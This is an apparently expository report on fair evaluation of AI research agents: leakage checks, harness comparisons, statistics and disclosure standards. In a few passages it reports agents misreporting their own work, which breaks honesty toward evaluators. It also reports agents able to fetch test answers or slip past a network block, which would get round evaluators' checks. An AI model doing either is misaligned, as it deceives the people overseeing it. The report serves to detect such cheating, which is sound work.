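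After each run, ResearchGym uses an inspection agent to read the logs, the code-change history and the modified files. During development, ResearchGym planted known kinds of cheating and refined the agent's instructions until its performance was judged satisfactory. Planting cases is a good way to test any audit, but an evaluator should keep some back for a final test, because an inspector will look better on the cases used to refine its instructions than on new ones.

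For model-building tasks in particular, the evaluator can also rerun the agent's final program in a sealed container that holds only the original task files and the permitted checkpoints. If the score drops by more than a change of random seed would explain, the solution probably relied on something else. The rerun won't catch answers that the agent wrote into the program, so someone should also read the code.

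The other check uses mistakes in the test labels. Suppose reviewers find 50 wrong labels in a test set with two classes. A model with 95% accuracy should match only two or three of them, since matching a wrong label means making an error. A submission that matches all 50 almost certainly contains copied labels. The check is weaker if the training data has the same kind of mistakes, because a model may have learned to repeat them without access to the test labels.

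### What sealing costs and what it leaves in place

Sealing an evaluation off from the internet makes it a poorer guide to how an agent would perform in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that internet access can be valuable to documentation agents outside the test. Search raised accuracy on MedXpertQA by 12 points, with hardly any leaked answers. In a sealed evaluation, an agent that builds models can't read the current documentation for a library that has changed since the agent's language model was trained. An evaluator can supply that documentation along with the list of permitted checkpoints, much as Avanesyan and colleagues supply papers.

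The loss may be smaller than it sounds. On seven of their twelve offline problems, at least one of the eight language models they tested scored higher on average than the expert reference solution. Open access doesn't guarantee good research either. None of the 135 submissions in Into the Unknown met all the conditions, even though the agents had the whole internet and no time limit. An integrity check failed 114 of the submissions, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. The two benchmarks set very different tasks, so we can't determine what the network contributed by comparing them.

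Some evaluators remove internet access in the hope of getting more original ideas. In earlier experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents had struggled to come up with anything new, and the company suspected that they were paying too much attention to existing pull requests. It removed internet access for the next experiment, which included the newer models Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning solutions all resembled work in the literature. The experiment can't show whether removing access helped, because the models had also changed, but it does show that agents can produce familiar ideas without looking anything up.

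They can do so because the language model retains much of what it read in training, whatever the network policy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI describe a test in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen it were given thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their task was to recall and implement it, with or without network access.

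OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage into training data as reasons for abandoning a widely used coding benchmark. In DoGBench, all four agents whose models have a published knowledge cut-off scored lower on tasks from after that date, which may also be a sign of leakage. Later tasks may be harder, though, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the models remembered the earlier ones.

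Choosing recent tasks helps for a while. ResearchGym uses five papers from 2025 because they probably appeared after the training data of widely used models ended. A language model trained in 2026 may well have all five in its training data. An evaluator who reuses such tasks should compare each paper's first public date with the new model's cut-off and replace any task that could be in the training data. Old scores on the replaced tasks are then not directly comparable with new ones unless the evaluator reruns the older agents on the replacements.

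## Comparing agents whose resources differ

Two agents on a leaderboard have rarely run with the same checkpoints, network policy and machine. Conditions can differ even within one benchmark. Lupidi and colleagues ran AIRS-Bench in two harnesses, AIRA-dojo and MLGym, and published a table comparing them. Both harnesses gave the agent one H200, a nominal 24 hours, cached checkpoints and internet access, but they differed in many other ways.

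| Condition | AIRA-dojo | MLGym |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Greedy tree search | ReAct, a single line of reasoning and actions |
| Offline mode | On by default, though the agent can turn it off | No such default listed |
| Time limit per program | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Validation | Cross-validation | One 70–30 split |
| Published note about the cache | In the debugging prompt | In the opening prompt, with a command for finding the cache |
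| Test scores | For every solution | For the final submission only |

Lupidi and colleagues write that they told all agents about the cache, so AIRA-dojo's opening prompt probably mentioned it, but the published template doesn't include the wording. An MLGym agent works at a command line and can list the cached models before choosing one. An AIRA-dojo agent writes a whole program at each step, so it would have to use one of those programs to list them.

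Two language models ran with a full search in both harnesses: GPT-4o and CWM, an open code model from Meta.

| Language model | Score in AIRA-dojo | Score in MLGym | Valid runs in AIRA-dojo | Valid runs in MLGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.178 | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| CWM | 0.287 | 0.302 | 73.5% | 91.0% |

GPT-4o did much better in AIRA-dojo than in MLGym, while CWM did slightly better in MLGym. Failed runs count as zero, so dividing each score by the share of valid runs gives a rough average for the valid runs alone. That average is 0.40 in AIRA-dojo and 0.22 in MLGym for GPT-4o, and 0.39 and 0.33 for CWM. Valid solutions were therefore better in AIRA-dojo with both models. CWM scored slightly higher in MLGym because it submitted valid solutions more often there, and the difference of 0.015 may be chance.

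The GPU can't explain GPT-4o's gap, and neither can the mere presence of a cache. The offline default is an unlikely cause too, because AIRA-dojo has the stricter default and GPT-4o scored higher there. Beyond that, the data can't separate the remaining differences, since nobody ran greedy search in MLGym or ReAct in AIRA-dojo. The scaffold is the likeliest cause. Within AIRA-dojo, GPT-4o scored 0.057 when it had only one attempt and 0.309 with greedy search, a far larger difference than the one between the harnesses. (A single attempt also uses much less of the 24 hours.)

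Comparing results across tasks could test whether checkpoints contributed to GPT-4o's advantage in AIRA-dojo. If GPT-4o found or loaded them more easily there, its advantage should be large on the twelve tasks with text, mathematics or code and small on the eight with molecules, proteins or time series.

### The AIDE agent in a new environment

Toledo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the harness. On MLE-bench Lite, they raised AIDE's medal rate by 10.68 points, from the published 35.2% to 45.9%. Both sets of runs used the same language model, o1-preview, so a better model can't be the reason. Another table in their paper lists the published result as 34.3%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, which would make the gain 11.6 points. If the new runs had a similar error, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, and a gain three times that size is unlikely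 to be luck.

The larger GPU and the new implementation of AIDE remain possible causes. Toledo and colleagues also cut the time limit for a single program from nine hours to four, after preliminary experiments showed no loss from the shorter limit. More computing power may not be the cause, because AIDE's medal rate in AIRA-dojo levelled off within the first day and didn't recover in runs extended to 90 hours. However, an A10 might not reach that plateau in a day, and an H200 can also train larger models. Testing one change at a time would show which ones mattered, but it would require another language model because OpenAI has retired o1-preview.

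The gain is also large compared with the improvements that researchers usually report. With DeepSeek R1 in AIRA-dojo, new operators raised the medal rate by 5.7 points, to 45.5%. Comparing that result with AIDE's published 35.2% would have shown a gain of 10.3 points, nearly twice as much. Toledo and colleagues avoided this inflated figure by rerunning AIDE in their own harness, and anyone who proposes a new scaffold should likewise rerun the old one.

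### What a table of published scores can support

Reruns are expensive, so most comparisons use published scores. Chen and colleagues list results from 15 agents on all 75 MLE-bench competitions. A selection of these results shows how much the agents' conditions vary.

| Agent | Language model | Hardware and time | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | V100, 12 hours | 35.1% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | A100, 24 hours | 56.0% |
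| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Two H100s, 24 hours | 62.7% |
| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported, 12 hours | 64.9% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | H200, 12 hours | 65.3% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100, 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100, 48 hours | 76.0% |

Chen and colleagues say their comparison is meant as context and is not controlled. Their table has no column for checkpoints or network access, so two rows with the same GPU and time limit may still differ in what the agents could download.

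MLEvolve scored 65.3% in 12 hours on an H200, and AIBuildAI-2 scored 70.7% in 24 hours on an A100. These results can't establish which scaffold is better because the language model, GPU and time limit all differ. MARS and MARS+ are more comparable because they share a language model. MARS+ had two faster GPUs and scored 6.7 points higher, but it may also differ from MARS in other ways.

The two Pro² Agent rows differ only in time, but each comes from a single run per competition. With the second day, the agent won 57 medals instead of 53, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. If we treat the 150 runs as independent, the standard error of that gain is about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that the second day helped.

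The same paper's PostTrainBench results have a similar problem. Pro² Agent scored 30.7% with 24 hours on an A100, and Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold scored 28.6% with 10 hours on an H100. An H100 is perhaps two to three times as fast as an A100, so the amount of training may have been about equal, but Pro² Agent had 14 more hours to read, plan and debug.

Chen and colleagues' controlled experiment on MLE-bench Lite is better evidence for their scaffold because Pro² Agent and two simpler variants had the same language models, tools and time. The first complete solution won a medal in 57.6% of runs for Pro² Agent, 28.8% for a variant that searched for relevant methods first, and 12.1% for one that went straight to coding. After five working solutions, the rates were 66.7%, 36.4% and 30.3%. Counting solutions instead of hours favors an agent that does more work before each one,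 but Pro² Agent took only 11 minutes on average to build its first.

### Designs that hold conditions equal

In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems they had built. Both groups got the same starting solution, the same machine with one to six H100s, and the same way to check their scores. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents ran on o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

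Under equal conditions, whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time budget. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The larger budgets cover several attempts and only the best counts, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best of four attempts. This rule suits agents whose results vary widely. Most of the agents' solutions scored near zero, but they produced new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very good one.

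Wijk and colleagues' figures for agents are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses run logs from the evaluation organization METR, reports a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on the seven problems. This rate is based on pass-or-fail results, so it can't be compared directly with the human scores. The lesson about time limits still applies, including to comparisons between agents. In AIRA-dojo, Toledo and colleagues' greedy and tree-search agents performed clearly differently after three hours but about the same after ten. In the 90-hour runs, they improved together until about hour 50, when the tree-search agent began to overfit and fell behind.

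In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare search strategies alone, so they gave six agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor, software for running experiments, and split between validation and test data. Each agent kept its own prompts, memory and way of choosing what to try next. In each of the 18 tasks, the agent had to improve existing research code, with three runs per task and 100 steps per run. A step is one run of the validation command, so the step limit doesn't restrict how long an agent can think between steps.

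The score is the improvement over the starting code as a share of the metric's full range, with any loss counted as zero. The AI Scientist v2, an elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, which simply keeps any change that improves the validation score, averaged 0.192. The two systems used the same tools and language model, so those can't easily explain the near tie. Zou and colleagues also found no significant association between the final score and the tokens or hours used. This suggests that leaving both uncapped did little harm here, though six agents are a small sample.

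*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) held the harness fixed to compare language models. It moved seven existing benchmarks, mostly about using tools, websites and databases, into one shared harness and kept each benchmark's own success test. Scores changed substantially in both directions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a database task rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, largely because the new tool-call format caused fewer parsing errors. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on three customer-service tasks fell by 11 to 36 points.

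Zhu and colleagues can also replace the live web with fixed snapshots, so that every model sees the same pages. On tasks that depend heavily on search, matched runs with and without the live web gave substantially different results. A mirror can similarly give every agent the same checkpoints, but given the UniACE result, scores from a mirror and from the live hub may not be interchangeable.

### When equal conditions favor one agent

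A comparison can be unfair even when agents share a harness. On a retail customer-service task, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%, but in the UniACE harness GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. This reversal is unlikely to mean that the older model is better at customer service. Zhu and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short tool calls that the harness could execute directly, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed the calls or broke the format.

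FML-bench may contain a milder case, in which shared tools put AIRA's tree-search agent at a disadvantage. The agent came last there, behind AIDE, but it had beaten AIDE by 47% to 39.8% in AIRA-dojo with DeepSeek R1. The tasks and language models also differ, so the shared tools may not be responsible. But FML-bench's editor makes one model call per edit and has no loop for compiler feedback, which would handicap any agent designed around better tools. Equal hardware can also handicap an agent designed for eight GPUs.

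The usual reply is that no condition is neutral, so the best an evaluator can do is fix one and describe it. Zhu and colleagues make this argument and don't claim to have removed the effect of the harness. It is a good reason to report the results, but not to rank agents by them.

A stronger reply is to test whether the ranking holds when conditions change. The evaluator runs each agent once in the shared setup and once in the setup its developers recommend, with the same limit on total cost. If the same agent wins both times, the objection is much weaker. If the order reverses, the better agent depends on the setup, and a buyer should look at the results from the setup closest to their own. Developers should also get a few practice tasks in the shared harness beforehand, so that a formatting mismatch isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

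### A two-by-two test of cache and network

For checkpoints and network access, an evaluator can measure the effect of the conditions directly by running the same agent in all four combinations. Call the average scores N (neither), C (cache only), W (network only) and B (both). Then

cache effect = [(C − N) + (B − W)] / 2

network effect = [(W − N) + (B − C)] / 2

interaction = (B − W) − (C − N)

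The first two are the main effects, each averaged over both settings of the other resource. The interaction is the amount by which network access changes the value of the cache. With invented medal rates, the results might be:

| | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| Cache off | N = 30% | W = 44% |
| Cache on | C = 46% | B = 50% |

The cache adds 16 points for an agent that can't download anything and only 6 for one that can, so its main effect is (16 + 6) / 2 = 11 points. The main effect of network access is (14 + 4) / 2 = 9 points, and the interaction is 6 − 16 = −10 points. We should expect a negative interaction because both resources supply checkpoints, so the second adds less than the first. The cache's main effect of 11 points describes neither situation well, so the evaluator should publish all four averages.

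C − N measures the value of having pretrained models at all. B − W measures what a cache adds for agents that could download the same models anyway, mainly by saving time and avoiding rate limits. B − C measures what the open hub adds for agents that already have a cache. This may include newer checkpoints but also leaked answers.

The experiment works only if nothing else changes between the four conditions:

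- "Network off" has to be an enforced block, not just offline mode.
- Software packages should come from a local mirror in all four conditions. Otherwise the network effect will include the value of installing a missing library.
- The prompt has to describe the resources correctly in each condition, so one or two sentences must differ. The rest should be identical.
- Runs from all four conditions should start together, in mixed order, so that a slow day on the hub or the cluster affects them all.

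To compare two agents, the evaluator runs both in all four conditions. If one leads by a similar margin in each, unequal access to checkpoints is unlikely to explain its lead. If it leads only when the network is on, its advantage probably comes from finding models or other material online. The evaluator can then subtract a plain recipe's score, as the credit measure does, to see how much of the lead remains after accounting for both agents' checkpoints.

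### How many runs a comparison needs

With the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite and ten seeds, each condition has 220 runs. The full design takes 880 runs of 24 hours for each agent, or 21,120 GPU-hours. For a rough estimate of the error, treat every run as an independent coin toss with a 50% chance of a medal. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 220) = 0.048

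or 4.8 points. A gap of 7.3 points, the size of the gain in the AIRA-dojo rerun, is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

The main effects are more precise than the interaction because each uses all 880 runs. Their standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 6.7 points for the interaction. The invented cache effect of 11 points would therefore be convincing, but the invented interaction of −10 points would not. Halving either standard error would take four times as many runs.

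Toledo and colleagues report smaller standard errors than the coin-toss formula predicts. Their best agent has a medal rate of 55.0% on MLE-bench Lite with 20 seeds and a reported standard error of 1.5 points. The formula gives √(0.55 × 0.45 / 440), or 2.4 points.

The formula goes wrong by assuming that every competition is equally hard. In Toledo and colleagues' results, the agent won a medal in all 20 runs of two competitions and in none of the 20 runs of five others. Repeating those seven would change the average very little. Most of the uncertainty comes from the competitions where the agent sometimes wins and sometimes doesn't. If p is the medal rate in one competition, the standard error over the 22 is

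√(sum of p(1 − p) / 20) / 22

The published rates give a sum of 2.5, so the standard error is 1.6 points, close to the reported 1.5. With ten seeds in each of two conditions and similar medal rates, the standard error of a difference falls from 4.8 points to 3.2. The 7.3-point gap is 2.3 of these standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in forty. An evaluator who keeps the results for each competition can therefore draw a firmer conclusion from the same runs.

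The smaller error covers only these 22 competitions. The agent's medal rates range from 0% to 100% across them, so if we treat them as a sample of the competitions it might face, the standard error of its overall 55.0% is about 8 points. More seeds would barely reduce that. The difference between two conditions can be estimated more precisely, because both use the same competitions and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. To generalize beyond these 22, the evaluator should compute the gap for each competition and divide the standard deviation of the gaps by √22 to get the standard error of the average gap.

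Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds per competition and preferably 20. They would rather run 22 competitions with ten seeds than all 75 with three, which takes about the same number of runs. This is good advice for finding out which competitions an agent is good at, because three runs are too few to tell much about any one competition. The choice matters less for the overall medal rate. By the formula above and their published errors, both plans give a standard error of about 2 points for a single agent, and the larger set supports a more general claim.

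They also recommend stratified bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. The evaluator repeatedly resamples each competition's runs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the medal rate. The spread of these rates gives the confidence interval. Because every sample includes all the competitions, the interval also excludes variation caused by differences in their difficulty.

All these calculations assume that runs don't affect each other, but runs that share a download quota do. An evaluator can guard against this by splitting the seeds into several batches that start on different days, including every condition in each batch, and checking whether the gap is similar across batches.

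## Disclosing the conditions and reading other people's disclosures

Few readers of a benchmark score can rerun the agent, so they must judge the score by what the evaluator published about the runs. The conditions below are easy to record during the runs but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| What to disclose | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Name, revision and release date of each checkpoint | Load the same files, and check whether a rival or record holder could have used them |
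| Everything the evaluator told the agent about its resources | Tell whether the agent passed over a good checkpoint or didn't know about it |
| Network policy, and whether a rule, a setting or a block enforced it | Judge whether the agent could have reached the test answers |
| Type of hub account and number of refused requests | Judge whether other traffic caused downloads to fail |
| Hardware, time limits and library versions | Match the conditions in a rerun |
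| Checkpoints that each run requested and loaded | Separate the choice of model from the method |
| Start and end dates of the runs | Work out what the live hub held and which language model was in service |

Hugging Face identifies each saved state of a model's repository by a revision. A model's name without a revision can be ambiguous because the owner can replace the files. For example, the AIRS-Bench cache includes Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model* (2023), which checks whether a summary is faithful to its source. Vectara has since put a successor, HHEM-2.1-Open, under the same name.

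The versions can disagree sharply. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a film summary that names a director and writers the source text never mentions. On a scale where 1 means fully faithful, the original open model scored the summary 0.98, while the commercial version of its successor scored it 0.26. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* avoids ambiguity about the version by citing the model as "Revision 7437011" and giving the year 2024.

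The agent's own language model can change in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same service name. Run dates therefore matter even if the agent never accesses the hub.

An evaluator who can add only one item to a typical paper should probably choose the log of checkpoints for each run. It shows which models the agents found for themselves and, if it includes failed requests, which ones they tried but failed to get. It also provides the information needed to compute credit against a plain recipe.

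### AIRS-Bench checked against the list

Lupidi and colleagues publish their prompts, a comparison of the two harnesses and the name of every cached model. The remaining gaps are mostly about what happened during the runs.

| Item | In the paper | Missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Names of the 193 cached models | Revisions, a release date for each, and names of downloaded models |
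| Instructions | MLGym's full prompt and AIRA-dojo's templates | The wording about the cache in AIRA-dojo's opening prompt |
| Network | Internet access in both harnesses, with offline mode on by default in AIRA-dojo | Any blocked sites, and how many runs went online |
| Hub account | Only that the cache was meant to ease rate limits | Account type and refused requests |
| Hardware and time | One H200 and 24 hours, or up to about 36 in AIRA-dojo with evaluation included | Processor cores, memory and connection speed |
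| Software | Versions of Python and of the library that loads datasets | Version of the library that loads models |
| Checkpoints per run | Models in the four record-beating solutions | Models in every other run |
| Dates | None | Start and end of the runs |

A reader can infer some of these missing details. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so the runs with that model took place in the roughly six months between those dates. The GPT-4o runs could be older.

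Filling other gaps requires the logs. The task descriptions name the public dataset agents are working on, so an agent could have looked for the labelled copy on the hub. A count of dataset downloads would help show whether an agent fetched the answers in any run.

Small errors in a disclosure can also change a rerun. The paper's comparison of the harnesses lists AIRA-dojo's offline setting as "HF_OFFLINE=True", but the debugging prompt uses two other names, HF_HUB_OFFLINE and TRANSFORMERS_OFFLINE. The shorter name is probably shorthand, but someone who copied it into a new harness could leave the loading library online without noticing. Publishing the configuration file is therefore safer than describing it.

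### The wrong date for the AIRS-Bench cache

Lupidi and colleagues write twice that the newest model in their cache dates from 2021. They identify it as DeBERTa-v3-large, but at least five entries on their list are newer.

The weights of Google's *flan-t5-base* (2022), a small model trained to follow written instructions, were uploaded in October 2022. BAAI's *bge-large-en-v1.5*, one of a family of models that turn text into vectors for search, was released on 12 September 2023, according to its page. The cache also has the small version from the same release. LLM Blender's *PairRM* (2023) chooses the better of two answers, and its developers uploaded the files in November 2023. An upload can come long after a model's first release, but the paper behind PairRM, *LLM-Blender* (2023), is from June of that year.

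| Cache entry | Date |
|---|---|
| flan-t5-base | October 2022 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 and bge-small-en-v1.5 | September 2023 |
| hallucination_evaluation_model | October 2023, or 2024 if the cache holds the successor |
| PairRM | Paper in June 2023, files in November 2023 |

The stated date is therefore wrong by about two years, perhaps three. Three reward models from the OpenAssistant project are probably also newer than 2021, since that project began in late 2022.

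The paper's main point, that the cache didn't contain the latest foundation models, still holds. The five newer entries make up less than 3% of the list, and none is a large model that can write text. According to the paper's descriptions, the four record-beating solutions used none of the five. The same explanation still applies to the low scores on SVAMP, FinQA and APPS, because a model as small as flan-t5-base wouldn't have closed much of the gap to GPT-4.

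The error matters more to someone who relies on the date for another purpose. For example, an evaluator who reused this cache to reproduce the conditions of 2021 would give agents much better search models than people had then. BAAI reports an average of 54.3 for bge-large-en-v1.5 on 15 retrieval tests. The best-known general search model from 2021, all-mpnet-base-v2, which is also in the cache, averages 43.8. A model like bge-large-en-v1.5 might help on the code-retrieval task in AIRS-Bench, although a model trained mostly on ordinary text may do less well on Java.

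The date also matters for contamination, because flan-t5-base came out a year after SVAMP and APPS, so a reader can't rule out from the date alone that it was trained on their test sets. Google's page for the model lists school mathematics problems and programming-contest problems among its training data, but that doesn't show that either test set was included.

An evaluator can catch most such errors without researching 193 models. A repository's commit history shows when someone first uploaded the weights, and the model must be at least that old. Entries whose weights have not changed since 2021 need no further check. For the rest, the evaluator has to check the paper or announcement. The history also shows changes to other files, such as a November 2022 commit in one branch of Google's *flan-t5-base* repository, in which a Hugging Face employee corrected the activation function in the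 configuration file. The same weights can give different outputs with a different activation function, so the revision has to cover the whole repository.

### What leaderboards ask for

The MLE-bench leaderboard lists each agent's language model, running time, date, and medal rate at three levels of difficulty. Chan and colleagues ask submitters to report results from at least three seeds with a standard error, and to report any departure from the default of 24 hours, 36 processor cores, 440 gigabytes of memory and one A10 GPU. The leaderboard has no column for hardware, checkpoints or network access, so readers have to look for these in each agent's own paper, if there is one.

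Source code would reveal many of the missing conditions, but 12 of the 26 entries don't provide it. Only three of the top ten entries have public code, compared with all of the bottom ten. This difference is partly due to age, because the bottom ten include the original 2024 baselines, and later entries often come from companies with a product to protect.

The leaderboard's leakage mark depends on what developers report about their own agents, so those who honestly report leakage get marked, while careless or dishonest developers avoid it. An unmarked entry may be free of leakage, or nobody may have checked. Every entry comes with grading reports, which allow some independent checking.

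*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* goes much further and publishes the logs of all its runs, about 2.5 billion tokens of language-model calls. The evaluators analyzed these logs and found that a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark had leaked data to the agent, so they dropped its results after paying for the runs. In a model-building evaluation, similar logs would include the code that the agent wrote, so a reader could recover the name of each checkpoint it requested. A mirror's download log would also show which revision loaded and whether another run's traffic caused a failure, which the agent's logs might not.

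AstaBench, a benchmark for scientific research agents from the Allen Institute for AI, labels each agent by whether it used the standard tools, a custom interface to them, or tools of its own. A leaderboard for model-building agents could label checkpoint access the same way, as "supplied cache only", "supplied cache plus logged downloads" or "anything". Labels take almost no space and let readers filter a table, but they hide large differences within the loosest category.

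### How older contests handled unequal resources

Kaggle faced this problem when competitors began to bring their own data and pretrained models. Its competitions commonly allow both if they are public and free or cheap for everyone. Many older competitions also made entrants name their outside resources in a forum thread before a deadline. This removed most of the advantage of having private data. Anyone who found a useful model also had to tell their rivals, and the organizers had to settle arguments about licences and what counted as reasonably accessible.

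Many later Kaggle competitions run the final program with the internet switched off, so competitors have to attach their checkpoints in advance. The organizers then have a complete set of the files that produced each result. Agent evaluations could do the same even if they allow open network access during development. The harness would save the checkpoints that the final solution needs, then run the solution once more offline. This requires extra storage, and some submissions would fail because programs that work online often depend on a forgotten download.

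WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, has long had a constrained track. It originally limited entrants to a list of training texts, so that a better score would reflect a better method rather than more data. Pretrained models undermined this because they had already been trained on other data. The organizers made a list of permitted models, which they had to keep updating. By 2024 it included versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In 2025 they replaced the list with a rule allowing models with public weights and up to 20 billion parameters.

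A size limit is much easier to maintain than a list, and it lets entrants use current models. But it doesn't control the training data, which was the track's original purpose. Agent evaluators face the same choice. A size limit keeps hardware demands similar, but only a list can exclude checkpoints that may have been trained on the test.

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run models. In its closed division for running models, every entrant must use the same reference model without retraining it, so differences in speed come from the hardware and software. Entrants can use other models in an open division, where results are reported separately. The closed division gives no credit for a better model, and its reference models become outdated and need replacing. Open-division results are hard to compare with each other.

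Of the three precedents, MLPerf's two divisions seem the best fit for agent evaluations. A closed division would be for comparing agents, with a fixed cache, a network block and one machine type. An open division would allow anything developers disclose, and would show what agents can achieve. Most developers would probably enter whichever division made their agent look better, so leaderboard organizers should encourage them to enter both.

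### Objections to fuller disclosure

Recording the conditions takes few resources compared with running the agents. AIRS-Bench had at least 2,800 runs. If each run loaded a model 12 times an hour for 24 hours, and each load added 100 bytes to a log, the logs would total about 80 megabytes. The evaluator would need about 16 hours to look up release dates for 193 models, at five minutes each, but would only have to do this once per cache and could start with the models that agents loaded.

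Publishing full logs takes more work, mainly because someone has to check them first. The 2.5 billion tokens from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* are perhaps 10 gigabytes of text. Storing them costs little compared with the $40,000 cost of the runs, but nobody can read that much, so most of the checking has to be automated.

Logs can contain access tokens, internal server names and a company's private prompts, and a precise description of a network block could help a later agent get around it. These security risks are good reasons to withhold some logs, but they don't apply to most of the disclosure list. Checkpoint names, account type and the number of refused requests reveal very little. An evaluator can state the kind of network block and its test results without publishing the firewall's configuration. A company can describe the machine its scaffold ran on without disclosing the scaffold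 itself.

Publishing full logs can leak answers, because the logs often contain working solutions and sometimes the test answers. Later language models may be trained on them, and agents with web access may find them. Evaluators can publish the conditions openly and put the logs in an encrypted archive, with the password on the download page. This keeps the text out of most automatic collection until someone reposts it unencrypted. If an evaluator wants to use a benchmark for years, it's safer to give full logs only to reviewers who ask for them. Outsiders then have to trust those reviewers, but they can still check the published conditions.

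### Judging a score that discloses little

A reader of the MLE-bench leaderboard might want to know whether Neo is a better agent than AIRA-dojo's. Neo's entry, from July 2025, has a medal rate of 34.22%, with a standard error of 0.89 points and a running time of 36 hours. AIRA-dojo's agent scored 31.60% with o3 two months earlier. Neo's language model is listed as "undisclosed", and its source code isn't available.

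1. **Check the gap against chance.** The gap is 2.62 points. AIRA-dojo's standard error is 0.82, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.89² + 0.82²) = 1.21 points. The gap is 2.2 times as large, so it's probably not just luck.

2. **Convert it to tasks.** A gap of 2.62% of 75 competitions is about two medals per full set of runs. The breakdown by difficulty shows that Neo won about three more medals than AIRA-dojo on the 38 medium competitions, 0.4 more on the 15 hardest and 1.4 fewer on the 22 easiest. A general advantage in skill would more likely appear at all three levels.

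3. **List the conditions that differ or are unknown.** Neo had 12 extra hours. Its language model is unknown, and the leaderboard entry has no information about checkpoints, network access or hardware.

4. **Estimate what each could be worth.** Another entry, PiEvolve, scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24 with the same language models. Its second 12 hours were worth 9.3 points. Going from 24 hours to 36 may well bring less, but Neo's extra time needs to account for only 2.6. The time difference alone could explain the gap, before the reader considers checkpoints at all.

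5. **Look for leaks.** Exploiting the four competitions whose files give away the answers could add up to 5.3 points, twice Neo's lead. Neo's entry has no leakage mark, but that only means that its developers didn't report any. The grading reports are public, so the reader can check for near-perfect scores on those four.

6. **Use the tasks to test for checkpoints.** The reader can sort the grading reports into competitions with images or text and competitions with tables. If Neo's lead comes entirely from images and text, better checkpoints are a plausible cause. If it's just as large on tables, they are an unlikely one.

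7. **Decide which way to lean on the rest.** For a ranking, the reader should assume that an undisclosed condition may have favored the agent. For a judgement about risk, a hidden handicap is the greater worry. A low score from an agent that may have had no checkpoints is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task.

The leaderboard shows that Neo, a system with an undisclosed language model, won medals in about a third of these competitions when given 36 hours, but not that it is better than AIRA-dojo. Two months later, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 reached 35.11% in 12 hours, a third of Neo's time. A reader who wants to rank Neo should ask its developers for its score after 24 hours, the name of its language model, and the list of checkpoints that the winning solutions loaded.
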